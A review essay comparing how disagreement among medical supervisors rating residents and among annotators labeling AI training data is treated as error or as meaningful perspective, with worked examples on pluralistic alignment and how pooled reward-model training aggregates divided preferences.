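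The calculations still produce an answer when this assumption is false. Suppose that Omar and Ruth like short answers and agree with each other on 90% of pairs, while Ines likes detailed answers and agrees with each of them on 60%. All three know which answer they prefer and always choose it. The earlier formula gives Omar and Ruth an accuracy of about 95% and Ines about 61%, which misrepresents her different taste as a high error rate. With only three annotators, the estimated accuracies reproduce the three agreement rates perfectly, so the developer could not detect the problem from those rates.

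Disagreement between supervisors is treated similarly. Mignemi and colleagues' model includes a term for how a particular rater treats a particular person, which they call bias. In the Taiwanese study, the corresponding variance of 0.12 counts as error whether a supervisor dislikes a resident or has spotted a weakness that others missed. It would count as error even if a group of like-minded supervisors shared the concern. Chen and colleagues themselves say that this variation is not simply a failure of measurement, because clinical performance depends on the patient, the setting and the supervisor's judgment.

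Whether a single value makes sense depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll place labeling tasks on a scale. Tasks at one end involve content that anyone can observe, such as how many times a name occurs in a document. If two people give different numbers, at least one has made a mistake. Tasks in the middle, such as saying what a picture shows, can be defined fairly well by instructions, though some pictures are ambiguous. Tasks at the other end, such as identifying sexist language, draw on people's own experiences and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement in these tasks, while still trying to reduce careless mistakes.

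Clinical ratings cover a similar range. Whether a resident checked the patient's allergies has a right answer, and supervisors who disagree can look at the recording. How well the resident tied a knot is less clear-cut, but Vergis and colleagues think technical skills suit standardized scoring better than teamwork or clinical decision-making. Whether the resident was warm enough with a frightened patient is even harder to settle with a scoring guide.

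A single correct value is also defensible when an institution has the authority to set one. A specialty society can decide what a resident must do to earn level 3, and a company can decide that its chatbot must not recommend a drug dose without a warning. A rater who applies a personal standard instead is making an error, even if that standard is good.

Raters can agree by following a rule that doesn't measure what people care about. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programs by how violent they were, using definitions strict enough to secure high agreement. Under those definitions, *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell into the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime show full of fights. The raters had followed the definitions, but few viewers would have agreed with the result.

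## The view that supervisors' differences are informed perspectives

Rater training has had disappointing results in medical education. Some researchers have concluded that it is aimed at the wrong problem, because many differences between supervisors come from expertise.

This view needs evidence that differences between supervisors follow some pattern, because a program would learn nothing from random differences. It also needs evidence that the differing judgments are sound, which is much harder to show.

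### Rating a trainee as a social judgment

Gingerich, Regehr and Eva (2011), in *Rater-Based Assessments as Social Judgments*, looked for an explanation of raters' disagreement in psychological research on how people form impressions of one another. People given the same information about someone often form different impressions. One person's descriptions of several people can be more alike than several people's descriptions of one person.

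But the differences have limits. Gingerich and colleagues suggest that supervisors may form one of a few possible pictures of a trainee. In one study they review, people wrote down their impressions of the same woman, and every description fitted one of three stories. In about 68% of the descriptions she was energetic, friendly and kind, in 16% insecure and nervous, and in 17% rude and domineering.

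Other research in their review sorts impressions by how warm and how competent a person seems. Analyses of clinical rating forms often find a similar pair of factors, interpersonal skills and knowledge, no matter how many items the form has.

A category such as "bright but cold" doesn't clearly match any score on a nine-point scale. If two supervisors both see a resident that way, one might give a 5 and the other a 7. Gingerich and colleagues regard converting impressions into scores as a possible source of error, so even on their account the form can create some disagreement that is noise. They also note that a rater's mood, or a trainee's resemblance to someone the rater knows well, can affect an impression.

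Ten Cate and Regehr (2019) make a bolder case in *The Power of Subjectivity in the Assessment of Medical Trainees*. They start with multiple-choice exams, which most people consider objective. Experts decide which topics deserve a question and sometimes argue about the best answer. If their pass mark failed half the candidates, they would probably lower it. On this account, what people call objectivity is an agreement negotiated by experts, or "shared subjectivity".

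How well a trainee handles one case only weakly predicts how well they handle another. Ten Cate and Regehr therefore suggest that competence lies in the interaction between a trainee and a situation, which includes the observer. One supervisor may find a trainee reassuringly confident, while another finds the same behavior controlling and arrogant. Both accurately describe how the trainee came across to them. Patients and colleagues will react differently too, so it helps the trainee to know that some people see arrogance.

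This argument works well for feedback but less well for promotion. A promotion committee has to decide whether a resident can safely work with less supervision, and a supervisor can be wrong about that, though not about having felt put off. Ten Cate and Regehr prefer statements such as "I am just not comfortable with you performing this procedure" because trainees would find them difficult to challenge, but that doesn't make the statements more likely to be right. They also warn that unrestrained subjectivity has repeatedly disadvantaged people from some social groups, and they still want assessment to be fair.

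### One chest-pain history, two supervisors

Suppose Dr. Lund and Dr. Osei watch the same first-year resident take a history from a man with chest pain. She asks about the pain, his risk factors and his medication in a sensible order, and finishes quickly. When he says he is frightened, she goes straight to the next question. Lund gives her a 7 on the nine-point scale and Osei gives her a 4.

Gaps this large are not unusual. *Seeing the same thing differently* (Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues, 2013) cites an earlier study in which assessors' scores for the same recorded performance ranged from 1 to 6 out of 9. To find out why, Yeates and colleagues filmed scripted good, borderline and poor performances by junior doctors and showed them to senior physicians in the north-west of England. The physicians thought aloud as they watched, scored each performance and then answered questions about their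 reasons. The researchers identified three mechanisms from the transcripts.

They call one of them differential salience, where different parts of a performance struck different physicians as important. Lund follows the questions and hears a complete, orderly history, while Osei keeps thinking about the frightened patient. Yeates and colleagues could not tell whether their physicians noticed different things or noticed the same things and weighted them differently. Watching a recording might change Lund's mind if he missed the patient's remark, but probably not if he heard it and thinks that speed comes first when someone may be having a heart attack.

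Criterion uncertainty means that the physicians had different and often vague ideas of the standard. The form told them to compare each doctor with what they would expect of one finishing the first year after medical school. Some looked mainly for factual coverage, while others looked for rapport, an accurate diagnosis or signs of independence. A single item, such as whether the doctor asked about drug allergies, could be decisive. The physicians had based their expectations on trainees they had known, and recent examples could shift those expectations. Osei, for example, might have just spent a month with an unusually gifted resident.

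The remaining mechanism is information integration, the step from impression to score. Most physicians formed an overall impression in their own words, then had to turn it into numbers for separate domains such as communication and critical judgment. Lund's impression might be "efficient and safe" and Osei's "doesn't listen". If that impression also leads Osei to lower the score for critical judgment, the form will record a weakness she did not observe.

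Differential salience best fits the idea of informed perspectives, since the resident both asked good questions and ignored the patient's fear. Criterion uncertainty looks more like something training could reduce. Yeates and colleagues suggest that seeing more examples might help assessors more than agreeing on a list of attributes. Osei's low score for critical judgment would be an error.

Yeates and colleagues say their results do not support claims about accuracy. They also caution that what people say while thinking aloud does not necessarily drive their decisions. For example, Osei might sincerely attribute a low score to the resident's manner when it was influenced more by the gifted resident she supervised last month.

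### How experienced supervisors form impressions

If disagreement came mainly from inexperience, experienced supervisors should differ less from one another. *Workplace-based assessment* (Govaerts, Van de Wiel and colleagues, 2012) compared Dutch supervisors of trainee family doctors, 18 of whom had at least seven years' experience in the role and 16 of whom had less. All had been trained to observe and evaluate trainees.

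The supervisors watched two recordings of final-year medical students with real patients. In one, a six-minute consultation about eczema, the student communicated badly. In the other, an 18-minute consultation about angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart), the student's performance was more mixed. Supervisors stopped each recording when they felt able to judge the student, gave a rating while thinking aloud, then watched the rest and rated the student again.

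Most supervisors began to form an impression of the student as a person right away. In the eczema case, all 28 supervisors whose early judgments entered the analysis had inferred something about the student's knowledge, character or intentions. One called him an authoritarian doctor, and another thought he listened attentively. In the angina case, one supervisor said the student's knowledge was definitely adequate and another said it was inadequate. These two judgments seem incompatible, and a knowledge test could help settle which is right.

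Govaerts and colleagues identified 17 dimensions the supervisors used, including empathy, physical examination and time management. They measured disagreement by the percentage of supervisors who mentioned each one. A figure near 0% or 100% means supervisors agree on whether a dimension is worth mentioning, while 50% means they are as divided as possible. Nearly everyone mentioned some aspect of the doctor-patient relationship, but after the full eczema recording, only 50% of the experienced supervisors and 44% of the others mentioned empathy.

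Govaerts and colleagues found no consistent link between experience and the amount of disagreement, but experience did affect what supervisors paid attention to. In final judgments of the angina case, the median experienced supervisor devoted about 21% of statements to features of that particular case, such as the patient's behavior and the student's effect on him, compared with about 7% for the median supervisor in the other group. Experienced supervisors therefore seem to take more account of context, as the argument for informed perspectives requires. But the researchers did not measure whether experienced supervisors judged the students more accurately. The participants were also volunteers from one region, who could watch without the interruptions of a working day.

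On rating forms, scores for different domains often rise and fall together. Many researchers attribute this to a halo effect, where an overall impression influences every score. Govaerts and colleagues think that part of the correlation may be real, because the supervisors in their study had reasons to connect the domains. One supervisor thought that the student had examined the patient competently but criticized him for doing it in complete silence, which wasted a chance to build trust. That comment concerns both examination and communication, so it has no obvious place on a form that scores them separately.

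### Two to five views of each resident

If supervisors interpret what they see, some of them should arrive at the same interpretation. In *More Consensus Than Idiosyncrasy*, Gingerich, van der Vleuten and colleagues (2014) looked for groups of physicians who did. In 2012 and 2013, they showed physicians recordings of seven residents with patients. The physicians completed a mini-CEX for each resident they watched and described their social judgments, such as what they inferred about the resident and why they thought the resident had behaved that way. Forty-eight physicians rated at least one resident, and 34 rated all seven.

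Another 14 participants sorted the descriptions by similarity. Because people sort differently, the researchers used latent partition analysis to estimate the common grouping underlying the individual sorts. The descriptions of each resident fit well into two to five groups, most often four. Physicians within a group judged the resident similarly, while different groups explained the performance differently.

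The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in mini-CEX ratings these groups explained. For each resident, this is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{sum of squares between groups}}{\text{total sum of squares}}$$

This percentage would be 100% if everyone within each group gave the same rating and the groups differed, and 0% if all the groups had the same average. It ranged from 9% to 57% across the seven residents, with a mean of 32%. Everyone watched the same recording of each resident, so these are percentages of the differences among raters. The variance shares from the Taiwanese platform are not comparable because residents, activities and settings also varied there.

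Random groups would also explain some of the variation, because their averages would rarely be identical. For *k* groups among *n* raters, the expected share is

$$\frac{k - 1}{n - 1}$$

Between 34 and 48 physicians rated each resident. With four groups among 40 raters, chance alone would explain 3/39, or about 8%. The lowest result, 9%, might therefore reflect no real connection between the groups and the ratings. The mean is much harder to attribute to chance, since a random division into four groups would explain more than about 19% only one time in 20. A standard correction for chance reduces 32% to

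$$1 - (1 - 0.32) \times \frac{39}{36} \approx 0.26$$

A more serious concern is that the same physicians supplied both the ratings and the descriptions. A physician who has just given a resident a 3 has a reason to write something critical, even if the 3 came from tiredness or a habit of strict marking. The descriptions would then match the scores without explaining them. Habitually strict physicians could also end up in the critical group for one resident after another, and part of the 32% would then be level noise.

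Even taken at face value, the groups leave an average of 68% of the variation unexplained. Physicians who described a resident in similar terms often gave different ratings. Some of that difference may come from turning the same impression into different numbers, and some from the physicians' severity or their mood that day. Gingerich and colleagues conclude that the noise contains several "signals" that may be worth using. This seems fair, as long as it isn't taken to mean that most of the noise was signal.

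### Agreement on the facts, disagreement on their weight

When physicians describe a resident in their own words, their descriptions may differ partly because they write differently. Gingerich, Ramlo and colleagues (2017), in *Inter-rater variability as mutual disagreement*, avoided this problem with a Q-sort, in which everyone arranges the same set of statements. After rating a recorded encounter on the mini-CEX, physicians sorted statements about it from "most consistent with my impression" to "most contrary to my impression". They could put only a few statements at either end, so they had to decide which mattered most.

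Several physicians shared each of the main points of view on a performance, and their ratings corresponded to the view they held. The viewpoints differed mostly in whether they emphasized rapport with the patient, medical expertise or both. Physicians rarely disagreed about how to interpret a specific part of the performance. The doctoral thesis *Questioning the rater idiosyncrasy explanation for error variance* (2015) also reports more than one point of consensus per performance, in two samples and with two methods.

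Lund and Osei could easily fit this pattern. Both might agree that the resident asked the right questions and ignored the patient's fear, but Lund would rank the statement about her questions highest, and Osei would rank the one about fear highest. Their scores average 5.5, which suggests a middling resident. Neither supervisor saw her that way, and she could not learn from the average what to work on.

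Because the Q-sort requires physicians to rank statements against one another, it is well suited to finding differences in emphasis but may understate disputes about what happened. Gingerich and colleagues mention such disputes in an exam with simulated patients, where raters contradicted one another at 19 of 20 stations. At each of these, one rater commented favorably on at least one specific, observable behavior that another commented on unfavorably.

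Li, Kurahashi and colleagues (2024), in *When words are your scalpel, what and how information is exchanged*, found a similar division among specialists in palliative care, where conversation is a large part of the treatment. The specialists assessed the same learner in a simulated observation and identified similar strengths and weaknesses, but they differed substantially on whether the learner was ready for entrustment.

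Specialists who thought the learner was not ready focused on what information was exchanged, and regarded missing information as a gap in performance. Those who thought the learner was ready focused on how it was exchanged, and saw the same omissions as personal style or sound clinical judgment. Both groups had clearly noticed the omissions, so in this case they differed in how they interpreted and weighted them. Rater training that asks such assessors to observe more carefully is therefore unlikely to make them agree.

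Li and colleagues think this kind of variation may be inevitable and perhaps legitimate. But the specialists were surprised and concerned when they saw a summary of their ratings, which suggests they had expected to share a standard. A specialty could set a standard for some omissions, such as failing to mention a drug's dangerous side effect, but it is less clear whether to leave a prognosis for a later conversation.

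### What each rater had a chance to see

Supervisors also differ because they see different amounts of a trainee's work. *Taking Rater Exposure to Trainees Into Account When Explaining Rater Variability* (Boscardin, Wijnen-Meijer and ten Cate, 2016) examined this with 60 recent medical graduates in the Netherlands and Germany, who acted as new residents in a simulated hospital. Each graduate saw five patients (played by actors), ordered tests and presented a plan for each at the end of the day.

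Three raters scored each graduate on a five-point scale for seven aspects of competence. One acted as the graduate's supervisor. Another listened to the conversations between graduate and supervisor throughout the simulation but had no direct contact with the graduate. The third watched only the final presentation. The 25 clinicians rotated through these roles at random, so differences in scores between the roles are unlikely to come from differences between the clinicians who filled them.

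The researchers first estimated how much of the variance in scores came from raters in general. They then split each rater's effect into a part due to the role and a part particular to the rater:

$$\text{rater effect} = \text{effect of the role} + \text{remaining effect of the rater}$$

The role made a statistically significant difference for two of the seven aspects. Raters who saw only the presentation scored graduates 0.38 points lower on teamwork and 0.48 points lower on communication with colleagues. Accounting for the role reduced the raters' share of the variance from 20% to 18% for teamwork and from 19% to 15% for communication. Reliability for communication rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

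The rater's role explained about a tenth of the rater variance for teamwork, a fifth for communication, and little or none for the other aspects. Boscardin and colleagues note that raters already agreed fairly well, which left little disagreement for the role to explain. They would like programs to report separate scores for groups with different views of a trainee, such as nurses and physicians.

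This result may not support the idea that the perspectives are equally valid. Someone who watches only the final presentation has seen little teamwork and may be guessing. If so, the supervisor's score rests on better evidence, and a committee should give it more weight. Boscardin and colleagues similarly suggest that raters may need a minimum amount of contact with trainees before they give feedback.

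### Shared views can still be wrong

The partition and Q-sort results make it unlikely that disagreement is entirely random. But a program cannot use them to decide which views to trust, because a group of supervisors can share a misconception as easily as an insight. Gingerich and colleagues draw on research on warmth and competence, much of which is about stereotypes. North Americans, for instance, tend to regard elderly people as warm but not very competent. Several supervisors who call a resident cold may all have noticed how she treats patients, or they may all be reacting to her accent, and their agreement would look the same in a Q-sort either way.

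How much agreement to expect depends on the task, as it does with labeling. *The Reliability of Rater Variability* (Gingerich, 2020) compares clinical assessment with figure skating. Skating judges watch short performances with predictable elements, each variation has its own score, and organizers don't invite judges back if they stray too far from the consensus. Almost none of this is possible on a ward, though some of it is in a simulation.

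*Seeing the 'black box' differently* compares clinical tasks to soccer goals of different sizes. Inserting a catheter into a large vein is like a small goal because evidence and checklists leave little room for variation. Breaking bad news is like a much wider goal because there are more acceptable ways to do it, though a trainee can still do it badly.

For tasks with more room for judgment, the same review suggests collecting assessments until further ones add no new interpretations, rather than until the average becomes reliable. Qualitative researchers call this point saturation. If nine supervisors described the chest-pain resident as efficient and three said that she ignored what patients felt, her record would keep both descriptions, so she would hear about the problem even though only a minority had noticed it.

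## The view that annotators' disagreement should be kept

Some language researchers object to keeping only the majority's label for each item, because the other votes contain useful information. Others add that an AI system with millions of users ought to reflect their differing views, whether or not this makes it more accurate.

### From noise to signal

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that disagreement "is not noise but signal". They had asked people to read sentences from medical texts and choose the relation, such as "treats", "causes" or "prevents", between two marked terms.

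All the annotators chose "treats" as the relation between antibiotics and typhus when a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence on the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce and DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but a quick reader may see no clear relation between the two. Aroyo and Welty concluded from the disagreement that the second sentence was a poor example for teaching a machine how people write about treatment.

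They therefore recorded every vote. One sentence had 13 votes for "symptom" and none for anything else. Another had four for "other", three for "none", two each for "causes" and "symptom", and one for "associated with". If the dataset kept only the most common label, both sentences would look equally clear. The pattern of votes became stable with about 15 annotators per sentence, whereas in most projects a single person labeled more than 90% of the examples.

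Expertise did not remove the disagreement, as medical experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences. They also made a mistake that other annotators mostly avoided. One sentence said that a physician had identified the relationship between hemophilia and a joint disease. Experts marked the relationship as "causes" because they knew that hemophilia causes the disease, although the sentence did not say so.

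To filter out low-quality workers, Aroyo and Welty set aside the vaguest sentences, then compared each annotator with the rest. They counted an annotator as low-quality who regularly disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with anyone else. This rule protects a minority whose members share a view, but it would also remove a lone annotator whose view was unusual and sensible.

They also claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", but their examples do not support this. People can reasonably disagree about what the wartime sentence expresses, but not about whether antibiotics treat typhus.

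Barbara Plank, who studies language technology, introduced the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Her paper cites studies of disagreement going back to 2005, including one that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

By 2025 the argument had moved from usefulness to principle. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve variation as an end in itself (the German *Selbstzweck*), because it reflects the plurality of human values. They exclude labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button, though they admit these are hard to identify in practice. Experiments that test whether keeping the votes improves a model cannot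 show whether people's views deserve representation when the model gets no better.

Most annotation projects have not changed their practice to fit this view, according to *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025. The review also gives a reason to distrust high agreement. Crowd workers report that clients frown on subjective answers and may refuse to pay for them. Some workers therefore give the answer they think the client wants, which means their agreement partly reflects caution.

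### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Developers who keep disagreement in a dataset must still decide what a chatbot should do with it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic.

An **Overton pluralistic** model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If asked "Is it wrong to eat meat?", the model would give the main positions and the reasons for each. Someone has to decide which positions are reasonable, and if they are generous, the model could give a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one.

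A **steerably pluralistic** model can answer faithfully from a perspective that the user or developer chooses. If a user asks, "How would a strict utilitarian decide whether to break a promise to a friend?", the model would reason from consequences even if its usual answers put more weight on loyalty. Developers must decide which perspectives to allow, and describing a perspective with a broad label, such as a nationality, can produce a stereotyped answer.

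Group labels may also be poor guides to individuals. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. Traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. These figures are low partly because the requests differed so much, but they suggest that knowing a few facts about a person does little to predict what that person will consider harmful.

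A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 35% of a country's adults would answer yes to "Should the voting age be 16?", the model would answer yes in about 35% of runs. This is useful for simulating a survey, but less helpful to someone who asks once and gets a single opinion, in effect drawn at random. The model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, unless developers ruled some out.

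A single majority label provides none of the information these aims require. An Overton pluralistic model requires data on which answers people accept, a steerable one requires data on who holds which view, and a distributional one requires data on the proportion of people who hold each view.

### Why annotators prefer different answers

Annotating the medical sentences was a narrow reading task, and annotators' preferences between chatbot answers could differ for other reasons. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets that had previously been released with only combined ratings.

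MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair and said whether one answer was slightly or significantly better, or whether the two were tied. HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators gave each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs that Nvidia had removed.

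A pair counted as having diverging preferences if annotators favored different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Under a stricter test, which required a significant preference on each side, the figures were 11% and 15%.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories:

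| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | A request to "pretend" to be a piece of database software | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of a nonsense poem | 14% | 22% |
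| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe physical punishment for a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or say that it cannot be done | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the assumption behind a question | 20% | 0% |
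| Errors | An answer with a false claim or broken text | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair of answers can have several causes. For example, a long answer may also be more technical and contain a mistake. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, which probably helps explain why disagreements about safety and refusals were common there and rare in HelpSteer2.

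Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes, not annotators' errors. The table supports this only indirectly, because the researchers assigned the causes themselves. If two answers differ greatly in length, length is a plausible reason for the split, but one annotator may have skimmed the long answer and missed its best part. Asking the annotators could have helped tell these cases apart. Three of the researchers also differed among themselves when they independently sorted 50 new cases from each dataset, with a kappa of just under 0.6 for agreement on the full set of causes.

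The last row covers errors in the AI's answers rather than annotators' mistakes. One annotator may notice such an error and another miss it, or both may notice it and weigh it differently. Xu and colleagues take the figures to mean that pure annotation error accounts for less than 25% of the disagreement. But a careless annotator can cause disagreement over any kind of answer, so the row's figure is not an upper limit on the share caused by annotators' mistakes.

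Some choices may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes between stable preferences, weak or context-dependent ones, and answers that people give without having a preference. For example, an annotator who does not care about headings still has to give an answer. Zhang and colleagues' definition leaves out pairs with only ties and slight preferences, which removes many of these cases, but it cannot show whether annotators would make the same choice again.

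A dataset in which annotators marked the words that influenced them provides better evidence about reasons. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied social media posts that three people had each labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. On 405 (42.6%) of the 950 test posts with disagreement, annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

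For these posts, the researchers compared the words that each pair of annotators had highlighted, dividing the number both had highlighted by the number at least one had. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58% had a ratio above one half, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. These pairs resemble the supervisors who agreed on what a resident had done but not on how much it mattered.

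Most of these annotators, then, probably read the post correctly but may have set different thresholds for hate speech. But an annotator with no settled threshold would also waver mainly over borderline posts, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between the two explanations with only three ratings per post.

### How pooled training counts the votes

Most reward models receive no information about any of these causes. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. AI judges also tended to pick a winner when annotators disagreed, while reward models that predict a spread of scores were somewhat better at identifying these disagreements.

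Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what standard training does with a divided crowd. If a developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits a Bradley-Terry model, the rewards rank responses by their Borda count. This is a voting method named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In their version, a response's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

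Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses, and a response compared with itself has a one-half chance of being preferred. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can assign any reward to each response.

The proof is short. Training adjusts each reward until the response's predicted number of wins matches its actual number:

$$\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

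The left side increases with *r(a)*, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty for large rewards, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer response A by 1 point and 40% prefer response B by 5, where points measure how much a person gains from the better answer. Everyone votes for the response they prefer. The Borda counts are

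$$BC(A) = \frac{0.5 + 0.6}{2} = 0.55 \qquad BC(B) = \frac{0.5 + 0.4}{2} = 0.45$$

so pooled training gives A the higher reward. The average advantage of A over B, however, is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This saves the majority a little reading, but a poorer student may never learn how to afford college. People would be better off on average if the chatbot kept mentioning the grants.

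With two responses, the Borda count amounts to a majority vote. A third can change the result. Suppose that the 60% rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 100% | 0.63 |
| C | 40% | 0% | 50% | 0.30 |

Now B gets the highest reward, although 60% of people still prefer A to B. The change depends on where people rank C, a response that nobody ranks first. It doesn't depend on how strongly the minority prefers B, since B would also win if they preferred it by only a tenth of a point.

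Annotators could exploit this. If the 40% really thought that C was the worst response, an honest ranking of B, A, C would raise A's count to 0.70 and A would win. By pretending to prefer C to A, they make B win instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn more generally that people can benefit from misreporting their preferences under Borda counting.

Pooling works well when hidden influences, such as tiredness, add the same kind of random variation to the value of every response, which is roughly what the error view describes. Pooled training then ranks responses by their average value. But in the Pell Grant case, the variation is concentrated in one kind of response, because information about grants matters a lot to some students and hardly at all to others.

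A better algorithm would not solve the problem with the same data. The vote is 60/40 whether the minority prefers B by 5 points or by 0.1, but B has the higher average value in the first case and A has it in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average value from anonymous comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and proposes a method for datasets that include feedback from every type of user on every item.

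Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the loss can get. In their model, people choose more consistently when they care more, so the votes contain some information about strength of preference. The values of responses run from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how decisively people choose. If each person makes one comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which the best possible average value exceeds the achieved one by a factor of at least

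$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

With β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first more than 99% of the time. The factor is then about 2.5, so in the worst case the method reaches only about 40% of the best possible average. Ordinary groups of annotators may lose much less.

### Whether one person's 5 is worth another's 1

The example with A and B assumes that the minority's 5 points are worth five times as much as the majority's 1. But multiplying all of a person's values by ten would not change which responses that person prefers, so their choices cannot show which scale is right.

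The economist Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts. If he was right, the figure of −1.4 has no meaning either, and counting each vote equally looks more defensible. Amartya Sen replied that comparisons between people may be justified when judging their welfare. The encyclopedia also describes a later result: if people have different stakes in a decision, total utility is highest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. In the example, 100 people would give A a weight of 60 and B a weight of 200, but someone would first have to measure the stakes.

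Using the same rating scale does not make annotators' scores comparable. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that people can differ in how extreme their scores are on the same scale. An annotator who gives many 1s and 5s then has more influence on the average than one who stays between 3 and 4, even if they care equally. In a task such as translation, examples of a correct and an incorrect answer might fix the ends of the scale, but open-ended conversation has no obvious equivalent.

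Money is another possible measure. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. The annotators made more than 25,000 judgments and reported that each item took roughly 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Models trained with these amounts did better on benchmarks than models trained only on choices.

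The amounts were hypothetical, and a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so everyone's answers had the same spread. If the 40% who prefer B give amounts five times as large on every question, this correction removes the difference and A wins. If their amounts are that large only on this question, most of the difference remains and B can still win. The correction therefore assumes that people's preferences are about equally strong overall. Whitfill and Slocum did not need to defend this as a theory of fairness, because they treat the preferences as the developer's own.

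Strengths of preference are hard to compare, which is a good reason to distrust an exact average but a weaker reason to ignore the Pell Grant case, since few people would equate missing out on college with reading an irrelevant paragraph. Still, Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Annotators would also have a reason to exaggerate if they knew that strong preferences counted for more.

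### When people accept more than one answer

Pairwise comparisons make people choose even when both answers are fine. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tested a different format in Malaysia. They wrote prompts based on local online discussions about topics such as religion, language and work, and had three language models answer each prompt. For each answer, three participants judged whether it was acceptable and explained why. The analysis covers 20 participants and 107 prompts.

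For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers had majority support, meaning two or more participants accepted each. A dataset that recorded only one winner would omit the others. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult.

This does not mean that people disagreed about 79% of the prompts. When participants judge each answer with a yes or no, all three can accept two answers and still prefer the same one. A chatbot that gave only that answer would satisfy everyone. Chua and colleagues make the opposite point about comparisons, which always produce a winner even if people hardly care which answer wins.

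With three raters, a majority is also easy to reach. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, an answer would have had majority support with probability

$$0.65^3 + 3 \times 0.65^2 \times 0.35 \approx 0.72$$

and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such answers. The actual figure of 79% is therefore what random acceptance would produce. A stricter test, which required all three participants to accept at least two answers, gave 21.5%, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

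The participants' written reasons are more informative than the percentage because they show that people could explain why they accepted an answer that did not win. Chua and colleagues do not present the result as an estimate for Malaysia as a whole, and they chose topics on which they expected people's backgrounds to matter. In a larger study, researchers could ask people both which answers they accept and which they like best, to measure how often others would reject the majority's favorite.

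## Reward models that represent disagreement

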